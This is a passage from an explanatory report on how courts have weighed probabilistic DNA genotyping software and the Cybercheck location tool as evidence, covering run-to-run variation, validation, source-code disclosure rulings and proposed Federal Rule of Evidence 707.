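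If the DNA comes from one person, an analyst can compare the peaks with a suspect's profile by eye. If three people have handled a gun, the peaks from their DNA overlap, and nothing shows which person each one came from. Some alleles may be missing because there was too little DNA, and copying the DNA in the laboratory creates small false peaks beside the real ones. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), one of the fullest rulings on the STRmix software, Judge Marc Lemieux of the Superior Court of New Jersey found that people working by hand can rarely interpret anything more complicated than a simple two-person mixture.

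STRmix and TrueAllele handle such mixtures by probabilistic genotyping, which means estimating how well each possible combination of genotypes explains the peaks. The result is a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(peaks, if the suspect contributed) / P(peaks, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's explanation and a ratio below 1 supports the alternative. A ratio of 1 million does not mean that the odds are a million to one that the suspect contributed. Those odds also depend on the other evidence:

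odds after the DNA evidence = LR × odds before it

If the odds were 1 to 10,000 before the DNA evidence, a ratio of 1 million raises them to 100 to 1.

### How the random search works

The programs cannot try every possibility. They have to consider every contributor's genotype at every locus, how much DNA each person left and how far it has decayed. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (2014) puts the number of variables in TrueAllele's model in the hundreds. Both programs therefore explore the possibilities with a random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In STRmix it works roughly like this:

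1. The analyst enters the peaks and an estimate of how many people contributed.
2. The program starts from a randomly chosen combination of genotypes.
3. It proposes a random change and calculates how well the new combination would explain the peaks.
4. If the new combination fits better, the program moves to it. If it fits worse, the program may still move, with a probability that depends on how much worse. In the simplest version, a combination that fits half as well has a 50% chance.
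5. The program discards the early part of the search, up to the first 100,000 accepted moves, because the random starting point may have been a poor one. After that, it counts how much of the search each combination takes up.

The search occasionally accepts a worse fit so that it doesn't get stuck on the first reasonable explanation. In the long run, the share of time it spends on each combination is proportional to how well that combination explains the peaks, and the software uses these shares as weights.

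A small example shows how the weights become a ratio. Suppose that the main contributor's profile is clear, but the second contributor's genotype at one locus could be A or B. The suspect has A, as do 5% of the population, while 10% have B. If the search spends 80% of its time on A and 20% on B, the ratio at that locus is

LR = 0.80 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 13.3

The top line is the weight of the suspect's own genotype, and the bottom line is the average weight for a randomly chosen person. If a second run splits its time 78% to 22%, the ratio falls to 12.8. The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci together, so small differences compound. If 20 loci all came out 4% lower, the combined ratio would fall by more than half. Usually some come out higher and others lower, so much of the difference cancels.

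STRmix runs eight of these searches, or chains, side by side. John Buckleton, one of its developers, testified in *Caneiro* that all eight produce similar results about 90% of the time, and that otherwise one diverges from the rest. The program reports the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, which compares the differences between chains with the variation within each. A value near 1 means the chains agree. Buckleton said he might tolerate about 1.2, but called the cut-off "arbitrary".

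### Measuring the spread on a logarithmic scale

Likelihood ratios range from tiny fractions to numbers with 25 or more digits, so scientists compare their logarithms. On this scale, a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. Here are five invented runs on one sample:

| Run | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620,000 | 5.79 |
| 2 | 1,900,000 | 6.28 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 6.00 |
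| 4 | 410,000 | 5.61 |
| 5 | 2,300,000 | 6.36 |

The logarithms average 6.01, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1 million, and their standard deviation is 0.32. The highest ratio is more than five times the lowest.

That is close to what the Virginia study found when it ran TrueAllele twice on each of 101 matches from real cases. The standard deviation between runs was 0.305 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 2. If the results for a sample centre on 1 million and follow a bell curve on that scale, about 95% should fall between 250,000 and 4 million. Two runs should usually be within a factor of seven of each other.

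Whether a factor of two matters depends on the size of the ratio. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1 million gives a 99% probability that the suspect contributed, and a ratio of 500,000 gives 98%. Ratios of 1,000 and 500 give 9% and 5%, respectively. A weak result may also fall on either side of a laboratory's reporting threshold. If the threshold is 1,000, a second run could turn a reported match into an inconclusive result.

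### Repeated runs in different laboratories

The most direct test of this spread is *A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the FBI and ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped to create STRmix. The three laboratories interpreted the same input files with the same software version and settings, but used different seeds and computers. Changing the computer made no difference to the ratios, so all the variation came from the random search. The same language model, however, can give different text on another type of chip.

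Results from different runs on the same data usually differ by less than a factor of ten, though with default settings two runs can occasionally differ by that much. In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* (Bright, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), 174 participants interpreted the same DNA data, and the software's random search accounted for differences of less than one unit on the logarithmic scale.

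The participants' answers varied by much more than that. For the first sample, most of the reported ratios ran from 20,000 to 8 million, a factor of 400, and some participants called the comparison inconclusive or excluded the person altogether. For the second sample, which contained far more DNA from its main contributors, the highest ratio was only ten times the lowest. *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* ranks the causes of disagreement from largest to smallest:

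- the number of contributors that the analyst assumed
- the loci that the analyst left out
- local differences in deciding which peaks were real
- the random search

A defendant who asks only for a rerun with another seed is testing the smallest of the four. Rerunning the analysis assuming four contributors instead of three would be a better challenge, because it tests whether the conclusion holds under a different assumption, not just whether it is repeatable.

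STRmix sometimes returns a ratio of zero because its search never finds the true combination of genotypes. In *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, it returned zero for 17% of comparisons with mixtures of two estimated contributors and 9% with three. Some of these zeros occurred for that reason, and others because the mixture lacked an allele that the person had. A zero at one locus makes the whole ratio zero, however strong the match at the other loci.

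Laboratories check for such failures. *Pushing the Limits of TrueAllele® Casework* (Greenspoon, 2013) reports that Virginia's state laboratory examined each search for convergence and checked whether repeated results agreed within two logarithmic units, which still allows one ratio to be a hundred times another. A defendant should therefore ask how many runs the analyst made, which one went into the report and why.

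### When two programs disagree

In *People v. Hillary* (2016), New York prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary with murdering a 12-year-old boy. TrueAllele gave no statistical support for a match between Hillary and the DNA under the boy's fingernails, but STRmix's result favoured including him. The judge excluded the STRmix evidence because the police laboratory that produced the DNA data had not itself validated STRmix, so nobody had shown that the program worked with that laboratory's equipment and procedures. Hillary was later acquitted.

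A federal drug case in California produced a larger numerical gap. The defence had asked for DNA tests on two drug packages. Both programs' results for one item favoured the view that the defendant had not contributed, but Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports very different strengths:

| Program | Ratio in favour of non-contribution | Logarithm |
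|---|---|---|
| STRmix | 24 | 1.4 |
| TrueAllele | 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population | 6.1 to 7.2 |

The gap is at least 4.7 units, a factor of 50,000. Random variation cannot plausibly explain it, because two TrueAllele runs usually agree within 0.85 units. Someone who started with even odds would put the chance that the defendant had contributed at 4% based on STRmix's result and at less than one in a million based on TrueAllele's.

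Thompson traced the gap to differences in how the programs modelled the DNA, which peaks they counted and what mixture proportions they estimated, and to a special procedure for assigning ratios at some loci. He concluded that these analyses rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and need testing on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

Both vendors objected. *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping, of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023), which Buckleton co-wrote, replies that the two programs had received different inputs and that more similar inputs produce more similar outputs. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves uninterpretable DNA in mother and daughter double homicide* (2023) says that STRmix used only about 10% of the data and that both programs were right. It also points out that the prosecutor had hired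 Thompson to challenge TrueAllele.

The vendors' explanation is plausible because STRmix ignores peaks below a height that the laboratory chooses, so a faint sample may leave it with little to analyse. But this does not settle which figure a court should use. Jurors will probably view the evidence differently depending on whether they hear "24" or "16.7 million", even if both programs worked as designed.

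Programs can also give different results from the same inputs. *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (2023) compares STRmix with an open-source rival, EuroForMix. EuroForMix normally uses the single set of values that best fits each side's explanation, while STRmix averages over all the plausible values. When a person did not contribute to the sample, EuroForMix can often still find one set of values, such as an extremely small contribution, that makes their presence just about believable, and its ratio then stays near 1. Most other values fit badly, so STRmix's average gives a much lower ratio.

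A German expert group has advised laboratories to report any likelihood ratio below 1 million as inconclusive, partly because four programs had given results that differed by up to a factor of 10,000 on the same samples. The judge in *Wisconsin v. Troy Williams*, who refused to admit STRmix, discussed this disagreement in the ruling.

### Samples with known answers

Agreement between runs, laboratories or programs does not show that a ratio is right. To test that, laboratories mix DNA from known people and compare the mixture with the profiles of contributors and non-contributors. Every laboratory that adopts STRmix has to run this test on its own equipment before using the software in casework.

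A simple piece of mathematics says what the results should look like. Take every possible set of peaks E and average the ratio over people who did not contribute:

average LR = Σ P(E, non-contributor) × P(E, contributor) / P(E, non-contributor) = Σ P(E, contributor) = 1

If more than 1 in 1,000 non-contributors had a ratio of at least 1,000, they alone would push the average above 1. So at most 1 in x non-contributors should get a ratio of x or more. If a laboratory compares a mixture with a million non-contributors and 5,000 of them score above 1,000, the program's ratios are too high. This test works for random methods as well as fixed ones because it measures how often misleading results occur, not whether repeated runs give the same result.

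The software sometimes gives misleading results. The Superior Court of New Jersey cited a 2021 study by Riman's team that found ratios above 1 for 1.35% of non-contributors and wrongful exclusions of 2.07% of true contributors. In the FBI's validation of STRmix, the figures were 0.1% and 6.1%. Lemieux would not call all of these errors, because a person who shares many alleles with the real contributor by chance ought to get a ratio above 1. Defendants can fairly answer that a juror will not care whether the cause is a bug or a coincidence. Chance matches with very high ratios should be very rare, which protects defendants.

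The largest ratios cannot be tested directly. Buckleton testified that STRmix had been tested in 9 billion comparisons with people known not to have contributed DNA. That is enough to check ratios in the millions. In *Caneiro*, the ratio for one victim's DNA on a pair of jeans was 2.1 septillion, a number with 25 digits. The judge was reassured because an earlier manual analysis had also found that victim's DNA on the jeans.

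People disagree about who should test the software. PCAST, the presidential science council, wanted validation to include researchers with no stake in the method, and in 2016 it thought that mixtures with little DNA or very uneven contributions needed more work. Buckleton and his colleagues responded by combining tests from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. Lemieux treated the laboratories' data as independent because their analysts gain nothing if the software succeeds. He also relied on *An Inter-laboratory Comparison of Probabilistic Genotyping Parameters and Evaluation of Performance* (Boodoosingh, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), which tested 155 mixtures with eight laboratories' settings, and he described it as independent of STRmix's developers. But two of its four authors, Curran and Kalafut, had written the reply to Thompson with Buckleton, so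 calling the study independent is generous, though its findings may well be right.

NIST published the final version of its review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), in December 2024. The 2021 draft concluded that there was too little public data for outsiders to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation, including the use of these programs. The final version carries a notice that it implies no criticism of any past, pending or future legal proceedings, but defence lawyers can still make the same point as the draft. A laboratory's validation helps the opposing party only if the laboratory hands over the data, which should include mixtures as faint and uneven as the one in the case.

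### What the Forensic Statistical Tool's code revealed

Testing on known samples cannot show that the program running today is the one that was tested. New York City's medical examiner used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in thousands of criminal cases. After a federal judge gave the defence access to the source code, the software engineer Nathaniel Adams examined it. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, describes his findings that the code contained programming errors and did not carry out the method that the medical examiner had used in FST's validation studies. Among other things, the program left some loci out of the calculation without notifying the user.

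FST did not use a random search, so it would have produced the same ratio every time it was given the same data. Rerunning it on that data would have provided no new information.

The *Pickett* court cited STRmix as a second example, stating that analysts found errors after its makers had to reveal the code in 2015. STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal to claims about it in several of the case's briefs. According to its developers' paper *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022), a Queensland laboratory found the best-known error in December 2014, after noticing that an ordinary run and a database search gave slightly different ratios for the same person. The error slightly changed the ratio in 23 cases, for which the laboratory issued new statements, and made no difference in 37 others.

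Examining the code revealed one program's faults, and a user found the other's by calculating the same number in two ways. An opposing party would ideally have both the code and a working copy of the program.

### The disclosure that *Pickett* required

Corey Pickett was charged with murder after two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City in 2017. Traditional DNA analysis linked him to a ski mask. The samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified him as a source of the DNA on a revolver. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, then testified for two days at a *Frye* hearing. The defence asked for TrueAllele's source code before cross-examining him.

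Perlin answered that the code was a trade secret and that nobody needed it. He added that it ran to about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. Cybergenetics did offer an inspection, on these terms:

- the expert would work under supervision and on video
- notes would have to be handwritten, and the expert would have to give them to the company afterwards
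- any breach would carry an automatic fine of $1 million

The company later dropped the demand for the notes but kept most of the other conditions. Adams, whom the defence had hired, objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in biology and statistics for advice.

The appeal court ruled for Pickett. It held that a defendant facing novel software of this kind who shows a "particularized need" can examine its source code and records of its design, testing, bugs and changes, under a court order that protects the company's secrets. To decide whether the defendant has shown that need, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The court thought secrecy was meant to stop competitors, not defendants, from seeing the code.

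Perlin's estimate that reading the code would take eight and a half years is a weak objection, because reviewers can search the code by computer for the parts that drop data or convert weights into ratios instead of reading every line. The company's better argument was that more than 30 validation studies and publications already supported TrueAllele. However, Upturn, a non-profit group that filed a brief supporting access to the code, said the version used on Pickett's data was newer than every study the state cited.

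### Why *Wakefield* and *Gissantaner* admitted the results

Other courts have admitted the programs without requiring anyone to disclose the code. In *People v. Wakefield*, a murder case, New York's highest court held in 2022 that TrueAllele had gained general acceptance. The court relied on validation studies, published research and approval by the state's forensic science commission. It also rejected the argument that withholding the code violated the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him. A lower appeal court had reasoned in 2019 that Perlin was the person behind the evidence and that the defence could cross-examine him.

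This reasoning works for questions about design. Perlin could explain on the witness stand why TrueAllele weighs faint peaks as it does, but he could not identify a programming error he did not already know about. FST's developers could presumably have answered design questions well too.

*Wakefield* has not stopped challenges to other programs. According to a 2025 New York decision, prosecutors defended STRmix by arguing that an overwhelming number of laboratories had adopted it or were about to. Adoption is some evidence of acceptance, but these laboratories are the program's customers, much as lie-detector examiners were users of the machine in *Frye*.

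*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) applied *Daubert* instead. STRmix had linked Daniel Gissantaner to a gun, although he was estimated to have left only 7% of the DNA on it. A federal appeals court reversed the trial judge's exclusion of the result. The appeals court asked whether scientists can assess the method for reliability, "not whether it always gets it right" (quoted in *Caneiro*). STRmix passed because scientists had tested it on known samples, published the work and measured how often it wrongly included people. The court left disputes about the thoroughness of the testing for cross-examination.

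Run-to-run variation did not prevent admission either. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal court in Minnesota appointed a neutral expert, who wrote a 50-page report on STRmix. The court found that the likelihood ratios varied very little from one test to the next and did not overstate the evidence.

### Rerunning STRmix in the courtroom

Paul Caneiro was accused of killing his brother's family and setting fire to their house in 2018. His lawyers had more access than the defence in *Wakefield*. Their experts reviewed the STRmix code twice under protective orders, once for each version used in the case. The first review, in November 2022, lasted three days. The second was in May 2024, after New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that the hearing must cover both versions. The experts found no critical flaw in either review, but complained that they could not step through the program as it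 ran. Lemieux replied that one of them had never asked for help and that the other had not intended a deep search for bugs.

In the courtroom, the defence lawyer Christopher Godin ran STRmix on a laptop while the laboratory's analyst, Danielle Reed, watched and confirmed each step. With the original data and settings, he got results identical to the laboratory's. Because STRmix searches randomly, identical results would be expected only if both runs started from the same seed. The ruling does not mention a seed.

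Reed's laboratory had excluded one member of the family as a contributor to a sample. When Godin then entered that person as a possible contributor, STRmix gave a ratio of 9,730 in favour of including them. Reed said she was "freaking out" and asked for time to check her notes. She then explained that the laboratory had since changed its rule on excluding people where an allele was uncertain, and that she would not have excluded this person under the current rule.

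The figure was below the laboratory's threshold for reporting a match, and the judge still found Reed credible. But the test revealed, as neither code review had, that a human rule applied outside the software had turned weak support for including someone into an exclusion. Godin could find this only because he had the data, the settings and a working copy of the software.

Lemieux admitted the STRmix evidence on 6 March 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument. He was impressed that the program writes out every step of its calculations. A California criminologist, Steven Myers, had recalculated them in a spreadsheet and found three coding errors. The judge also held that a code review applies only to the version reviewed, but that testing an earlier version supports a later one if the program still works in the same way. *Regression test of various versions of STRmix* (Bright, Morawitz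 and colleagues, 2022) found that versions released over seven years gave very similar ratios for true contributors. All four authors have ties to the program's developers or come from its home institutions, but others can repeat the comparison.

A jury convicted Caneiro in February 2026 (CBS News, *Paul Caneiro found guilty of murder in New Jersey trial*), and a judge sentenced him to life in prison that May (Court TV, *Judge calls Paul Caneiro a 'manipulative, cold-blooded killer' at sentencing*, 2026).

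### Could a chatbot meet the same conditions?

Courts accepted these programs because evidence showed how much the randomness could change a result and how often results were misleading, not because the random outputs were almost repeatable. Most of that evidence does not exist for general chatbots.

| What supported the DNA programs | What a general chatbot has |
|---|---|
| Studies of the spread between runs | Usually none for the question in dispute, though either side can measure it while the model is available |
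| Tests on samples with known answers | Benchmark scores, mostly for other tasks |
| Numbered versions that a laboratory can keep | At best a dated snapshot, until the provider withdraws it |
| A seed that can replay the search | No seed in ordinary chat, and only a best effort through some programming interfaces |
| Some defence access to the code or a working copy | Anyone can ask it questions, but the provider keeps the code and weights |

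Testing on known samples was the only one of these conditions that every court admitting these programs relied on. None of the rulings depended on a recorded seed, and *Wakefield* shows that some judges will admit the results without the source code. In *Hillary*, the court excluded the results because the laboratory had not done its own tests.

An expert can supply several of the missing items by downloading a model, fixing its version and seed, and giving the other side a copy. The other side would then have better access than Pickett's lawyers had to fight for. The tests are harder to supply. STRmix does one job, and a laboratory can test it on as many mixtures with known contributors as it needs. A chatbot may read invoices in one case and maintenance records in the next, and its accuracy on invoices is little evidence of its accuracy on maintenance records. For the hotel's 200 invoices,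 the expert would need to test the model on a few hundred similar ones that a person had already checked, and report how many honest invoices it marked as inflated.

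## Cybercheck: location reports that the defence could not test

The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold Cybercheck to American police for placing suspects at crime scenes. Defence lawyers could not get the data behind even a single result, and they had no equivalent of the tests that laboratories can run on DNA software, using samples whose contributors they already know. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) identified 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use Cybercheck reports at trial. Juries in two murder trials heard Cybercheck evidence and convicted.

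### What a report contained

Investigators entered basic details of a case into an online portal. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, testified that software did the rest without human help, using more than 700 algorithms and only public data, for which police need no warrant. Prices started at $309 a case.

The software first built a "cyber profile" of the person from names, aliases, email addresses, phone numbers and other online identifiers. It then looked for times when a device with that profile had tried to connect to a wireless network. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Black* (2024), Mosher explained that phone apps constantly try to connect to open wireless sources, which have physical locations, so an attempt shows where the phone was. The same court's *State v. Mahdi* (2023) gives the claimed precision as about 25 metres.

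The report could be as short as three pages. It listed the wireless devices by MAC address (a code that identifies a device on a network), the times of the connection attempts and an accuracy percentage.

The doubtful step is finding the connection attempts. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation where Mosher had taken courses, told Wired that an analyst would have to intercept the signal or get into the phone or the network's logs. None of that data is public. Knowing where a router is does not show which phones tried to join it two years ago. When Wired asked where the connection data came from, a company employee replied that there was "no specific single source of information".

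### One result for two dates

On 2 August 2020, two men opened fire on a car in a driveway in Akron, Ohio, and killed a 20-month-old boy. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but warrants served on Sprint and Google produced nothing that placed him or his devices at the scene. In August 2022, a Cybercheck report placed him there. According to the report, his cyber profile had contacted two wireless devices near the address after 9 pm, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%.

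His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report was about the wrong day. A police employee had apparently entered 20 August instead of 2 August. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the correct date. Everything else was the same, including the MAC addresses, the time of day and the 93.13%.

Cybercheck gave the same answer to two different questions, which is more damaging than Copilot giving different answers to the same question in *Weber*. The company stands by both reports, and its employee told Wired that it is "not uncommon" to find the same profile and device at a location on another date. A man with regular habits might well pass the same router at about the same time on two evenings. The matching accuracy figures are harder to explain if the software calculates them separately from the data it finds for each day. If such scores were spread evenly between 90% and 100%,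 two independent searches would produce the same score to two decimal places about one time in 1,000.

The software may instead have ignored the date, or someone may have corrected the date on the first report without running a new search. In either case, the second report would be no evidence about 2 August. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that a forensics company examined a pair of identical reports in an Akron murder case, apparently this one, and told the court that such a match was "implausible". A log of the two requests would have shown whether Cybercheck ran one search or two.

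### What the percentage measured

Other reports gave accuracies of 97.25% and 98.2%. Mosher has testified that Cybercheck does not record how it calculates these figures, so nobody can tell what they are percentages of. If 93.13% were the share of past results that proved correct, the company would need at least 131 checked results, with 122 of them correct.

Mosher testified in November 2022 that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021, and that the person had turned out to be somewhere else in only one of them. This does not fit the percentages in the reports. If each location had a 93.13% chance of being right, about 199 of the 2,900 would be wrong, and even at 98.2%, about 52 would be. The percentage may measure something else, such as how likely an email address is to belong to the suspect. Or perhaps nobody checked most of the 2,900, since a person's past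 location is often impossible to confirm.

Some of the company's police customers described errors that are hard to explain by a single failure. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation served a warrant for an email account named in a report, and the provider replied that the account had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, detectives visited a house where Cybercheck had located a router and found a resident who had lived there for more than 20 years and had never had a router by that name. A Mississippi analyst wrote that the "possible suspects" in a missing-child case were "completely false".

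Aurora's police did find the reports useful in two of five cases, though neither led to an arrest. In Illinois, a report placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, and the police later learned that they had lived there. That is better than a guess, but finding which state someone lives in is much easier than placing a phone within 25 metres of a shooting at a given minute.

Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the prosecutor in Summit County, which includes Akron, defended the cases that went to trial by saying that detectives had independently found some of the same things. But police often gave Cybercheck the name of someone they already suspected. If 80 of every 100 such suspects were at the scene, a program that always placed the suspect there would be right 80 times, and each time it would match the detectives' other evidence. A fair test would have to include people known to have been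 elsewhere.

Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years. Cybercheck may therefore have been right about 2 August, but his plea does not show that the software had any information about that evening.

### What the company kept

According to Mosher, Cybercheck keeps only the data it treats as relevant, all of which appears in the report. It does not record where it found the items or how it connected them. Contrary evidence, such as signs that an email address belongs to someone else, supposedly lowers the accuracy score and is then discarded. Mosher told a Texas court that keeping everything was unrealistic because "it's zettabytes of data".

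A defence filing in another Akron murder case gives a much smaller figure for one search. NBC News, whose May 2024 investigation the AI Incident Database reproduces, reported that the software searched 1.1 petabytes, about a millionth of a zettabyte, over 21 days before it placed Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey Jr. at a fatal robbery. That is still a lot to store, but the company could have saved only the few pages or records that produced the match.

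Mosher also argued that Cybercheck did not need to show its work, because a skilled investigator with the report would "come up with the exact same results". The defence experts in the Coleman and Farrey case tried to test this claim of reproducibility. They could not find the social media accounts that the report cited, and it was unclear how the software had verified an email address that it attributed to both men. The company told Wired that analysts working with the police replicate its results by hand, but it did not explain how they could obtain Wi-Fi connection data from public sources.

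Nobody has shown that the results are repeatable either. The two Mendoza reports are not a repeat run, because the date changed between them. That change should have mattered, yet the conclusion stayed the same, which counts against the software. Without records, the results also cannot be audited, and auditability is a factor in the draft federal rule on machine-generated evidence. STRmix, by contrast, writes out every step of its calculation.

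Access to the code might not have been enough to test the reports. Malarcik says that experts in one case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code, for a program that searched public websites. Mosher had testified that there were about a million lines. The company did not answer Wired's questions about this.

### Mosher's earlier testimony

Because there was so little to inspect, the prosecution's case for Cybercheck depended heavily on Mosher's word. In April 2023 he told a judge in Boulder County, Colorado, that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases about child sexual abuse images. When a defence investigator contacted the Canadian authorities, prosecutors in one case replied that Mosher had never testified and that the defendant had pleaded guilty on the first day. In the other case, the authorities had never charged the person he named.

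In June 2023, two months after the Colorado hearing, Mosher told an Ohio court that he had testified 13 times, but according to the defence he did not supply the list of cases that the judge requested. The Colorado prosecutors dropped their case that August and gave no reason in the filing that NBC News saw.

He also changed his account of peer review. He told two Ohio courts that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, then told a third, in October 2023, that the University of Saskatchewan had. The judge ordered him to produce the study. He sent a 47-page document from 2019 that appears to be instructions and names no reviewer. The university confirmed that it had a research contract with the company, but said it had not written the document and that no one had peer-reviewed the research.

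Defence lawyers accuse Mosher of lying under oath. An Ohio prosecutor called the Canadian episode "a lost-in-translation issue", and the company has used the same phrase. In October 2024 the Summit County sheriff's office confirmed that it was investigating whether he had lied under oath. None of the four Ohio appeal rulings on Cybercheck contains a finding on the question.

### The Ohio appeals

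In the two trials that ended in convictions, the defence did not challenge the evidence in time. Salah Mahdi's lawyer never asked for a *Daubert* hearing on Cybercheck's reliability, and Adarus Black's lawyer did not object. On appeal, Black had to show that the trial would have ended differently without Mosher's testimony. Mahdi also argued that his lawyer should have requested the hearing, and for that claim he needed to show only a reasonable probability of a different result. Given the other evidence, the court found that neither man had met his test, and it did not decide whether Cybercheck worked.

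That other evidence was substantial. A wounded witness had picked out Mahdi's photograph, and a shell casing carried DNA matching his mother, with whom he lived. But Cybercheck supplied the most exact evidence of his phone's location just before the murder, which happened shortly before 6:50 pm. The phone company records described in the ruling put the phone near the barbershop at 5:30 and elsewhere at 7:13. Mosher placed it by the shop several times between 6:30 and 6:45.

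Javion Rankin's lawyers did object to the report that placed him near a murder. In June 2023 they asked for its sources, data, algorithms and code. The judge ordered the state to hand over the software and data, and excluded the evidence when the state replied that it could not get the algorithms. The judge had also tried to replicate the results himself on Google, and he put images from his searches in the ruling. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the ruling in *State v. Rankin* (2024) because a trial judge may not investigate the facts independently. His experiment resembled Judge Schopf's test of Copilot, but here the defence lost its ruling as a result. A defence expert could have run the same searches and testified about them.

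A week earlier, in *State v. Carr* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals had reversed a similar order in the case of two brothers charged with murder. Mosher had said at a hearing that he would not "blindly send" the information to defence experts, even under a protective order, though in another case he had offered to spend days showing experts how the software worked. The judge gave the state 48 hours to produce the information, then excluded the evidence. The appeal court held that the judge should first have considered milder remedies, such as postponing the trial to allow time to subpoena Mosher.

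Ohio's discovery rule covers material that the state possesses or that is "reasonably available" to it. The court noted that Cybercheck sells only to law enforcement, which arguably makes its data and software reasonably available to the state. The court did not decide that question and sent both cases back to the trial courts.

### Why some courts caught the problem

| Defendant | What the defence did | What happened to the evidence |
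|---|---|---|
| Mahdi (Ohio) | Did not request a *Daubert* hearing | The jury heard it |
| Black (Ohio) | Did not object | The jury heard it |
| Rankin (Ohio) | Demanded the software and data | The judge excluded it, and the appeal court reversed |
| Carr brothers (Ohio) | Demanded the software and data | The judge excluded it, and the appeal court reversed |
| Mendoza (Ohio) | Requested a *Daubert* hearing | Prosecutors withdrew it two days before the hearing |
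| Sergio Cerna (Texas) | Requested a *Daubert* hearing | Prosecutors withdrew it during the hearing |

Cerna's case shows that a hearing can expose problems with a report. The report had placed his profile near a burned body through a wireless LaserJet printer, but by the hearing in January 2024 nobody could find the printer. The prosecutor, Lisa Borden, told Wired that she would have needed to authenticate the data. She withdrew the report before the defence had cross-examined Mosher, and the jury convicted Cerna without it.

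The demand for code is a weaker challenge than it looks, because it turned the dispute into one about whether the state had broken a discovery rule and how severely the judge could punish it. At a *Daubert* hearing, the party offering the evidence has to show that it is reliable, so missing records count against that party even if nobody broke a rule. A New York judge excluded Cybercheck in 2023 on similar grounds, because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted.

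Summit County prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck evidence in three more cases after Mendoza's. Withdrawing a report keeps it from being used against the defendant, but it leaves no ruling for later courts to follow. As of October 2024, the unfinished Texas hearing was the only *Daubert* hearing on Cybercheck.

The rules of evidence also apply too late to prevent an arrest. New York state police cited Cybercheck in their 2023 complaint against Edward Holley over a murder committed 20 years earlier. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that the Cybercheck evidence might not be usable in court.

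### The record to ask for first

A saved copy of the source for one connection attempt would probably have settled these disputes soonest. For Mendoza, this would be the web page or database entry that the software drew on to report that his device had contacted a particular router on 2 August, along with the source's address and the time of retrieval. It might fit on a single page, and a judge could understand it without a machine learning expert. The company could hardly call it a trade secret, since it insists that all its data are public.

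If the record existed, both sides could check it against the original source, and a second record for 20 August would show whether the software had found two visits. If the company could not produce the record for even one connection, the prosecution would have no basis for the location. Even with the record, the prosecution would still need evidence linking Mendoza to the identifiers in the profile to prove that the device was his and that he was carrying it.

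Rankin's lawyers did ask for the sources, but in a long list that also included the algorithms and proprietary code. The state answered that it had provided or would provide everything except the algorithms. The argument then centred on the algorithms, the one item the company had a commercial reason to withhold.

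## Draft court rules: proposed Rule 707, Ontario and New South Wales

Cybercheck's founder testified in support of its reports, so defence lawyers could question the founder about them. A prosecutor could instead try to have a detective read the report to the jury. In US federal court, Rule 702 sets the standard for expert opinions, but it does not clearly apply to a detective who typed in a name and printed the answer. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. Ontario has also drafted a rule on AI-generated evidence, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales already requires experts to keep records of how they use generative AI.

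### The text published in August 2025

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, quotes the draft rule's main sentence. The draft applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

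Proskauer gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. If a radiologist testified to the same thing, the judge would examine the radiologist's method, but if a clerk produced the report, the judge might ask only whether it was a genuine printout from the program.

The rule would have made little difference to most of the expert-witness disputes described earlier. Ranson, Oreskes and Autenrieth all used a model in their own work as experts, so the ordinary rules on experts already covered them.

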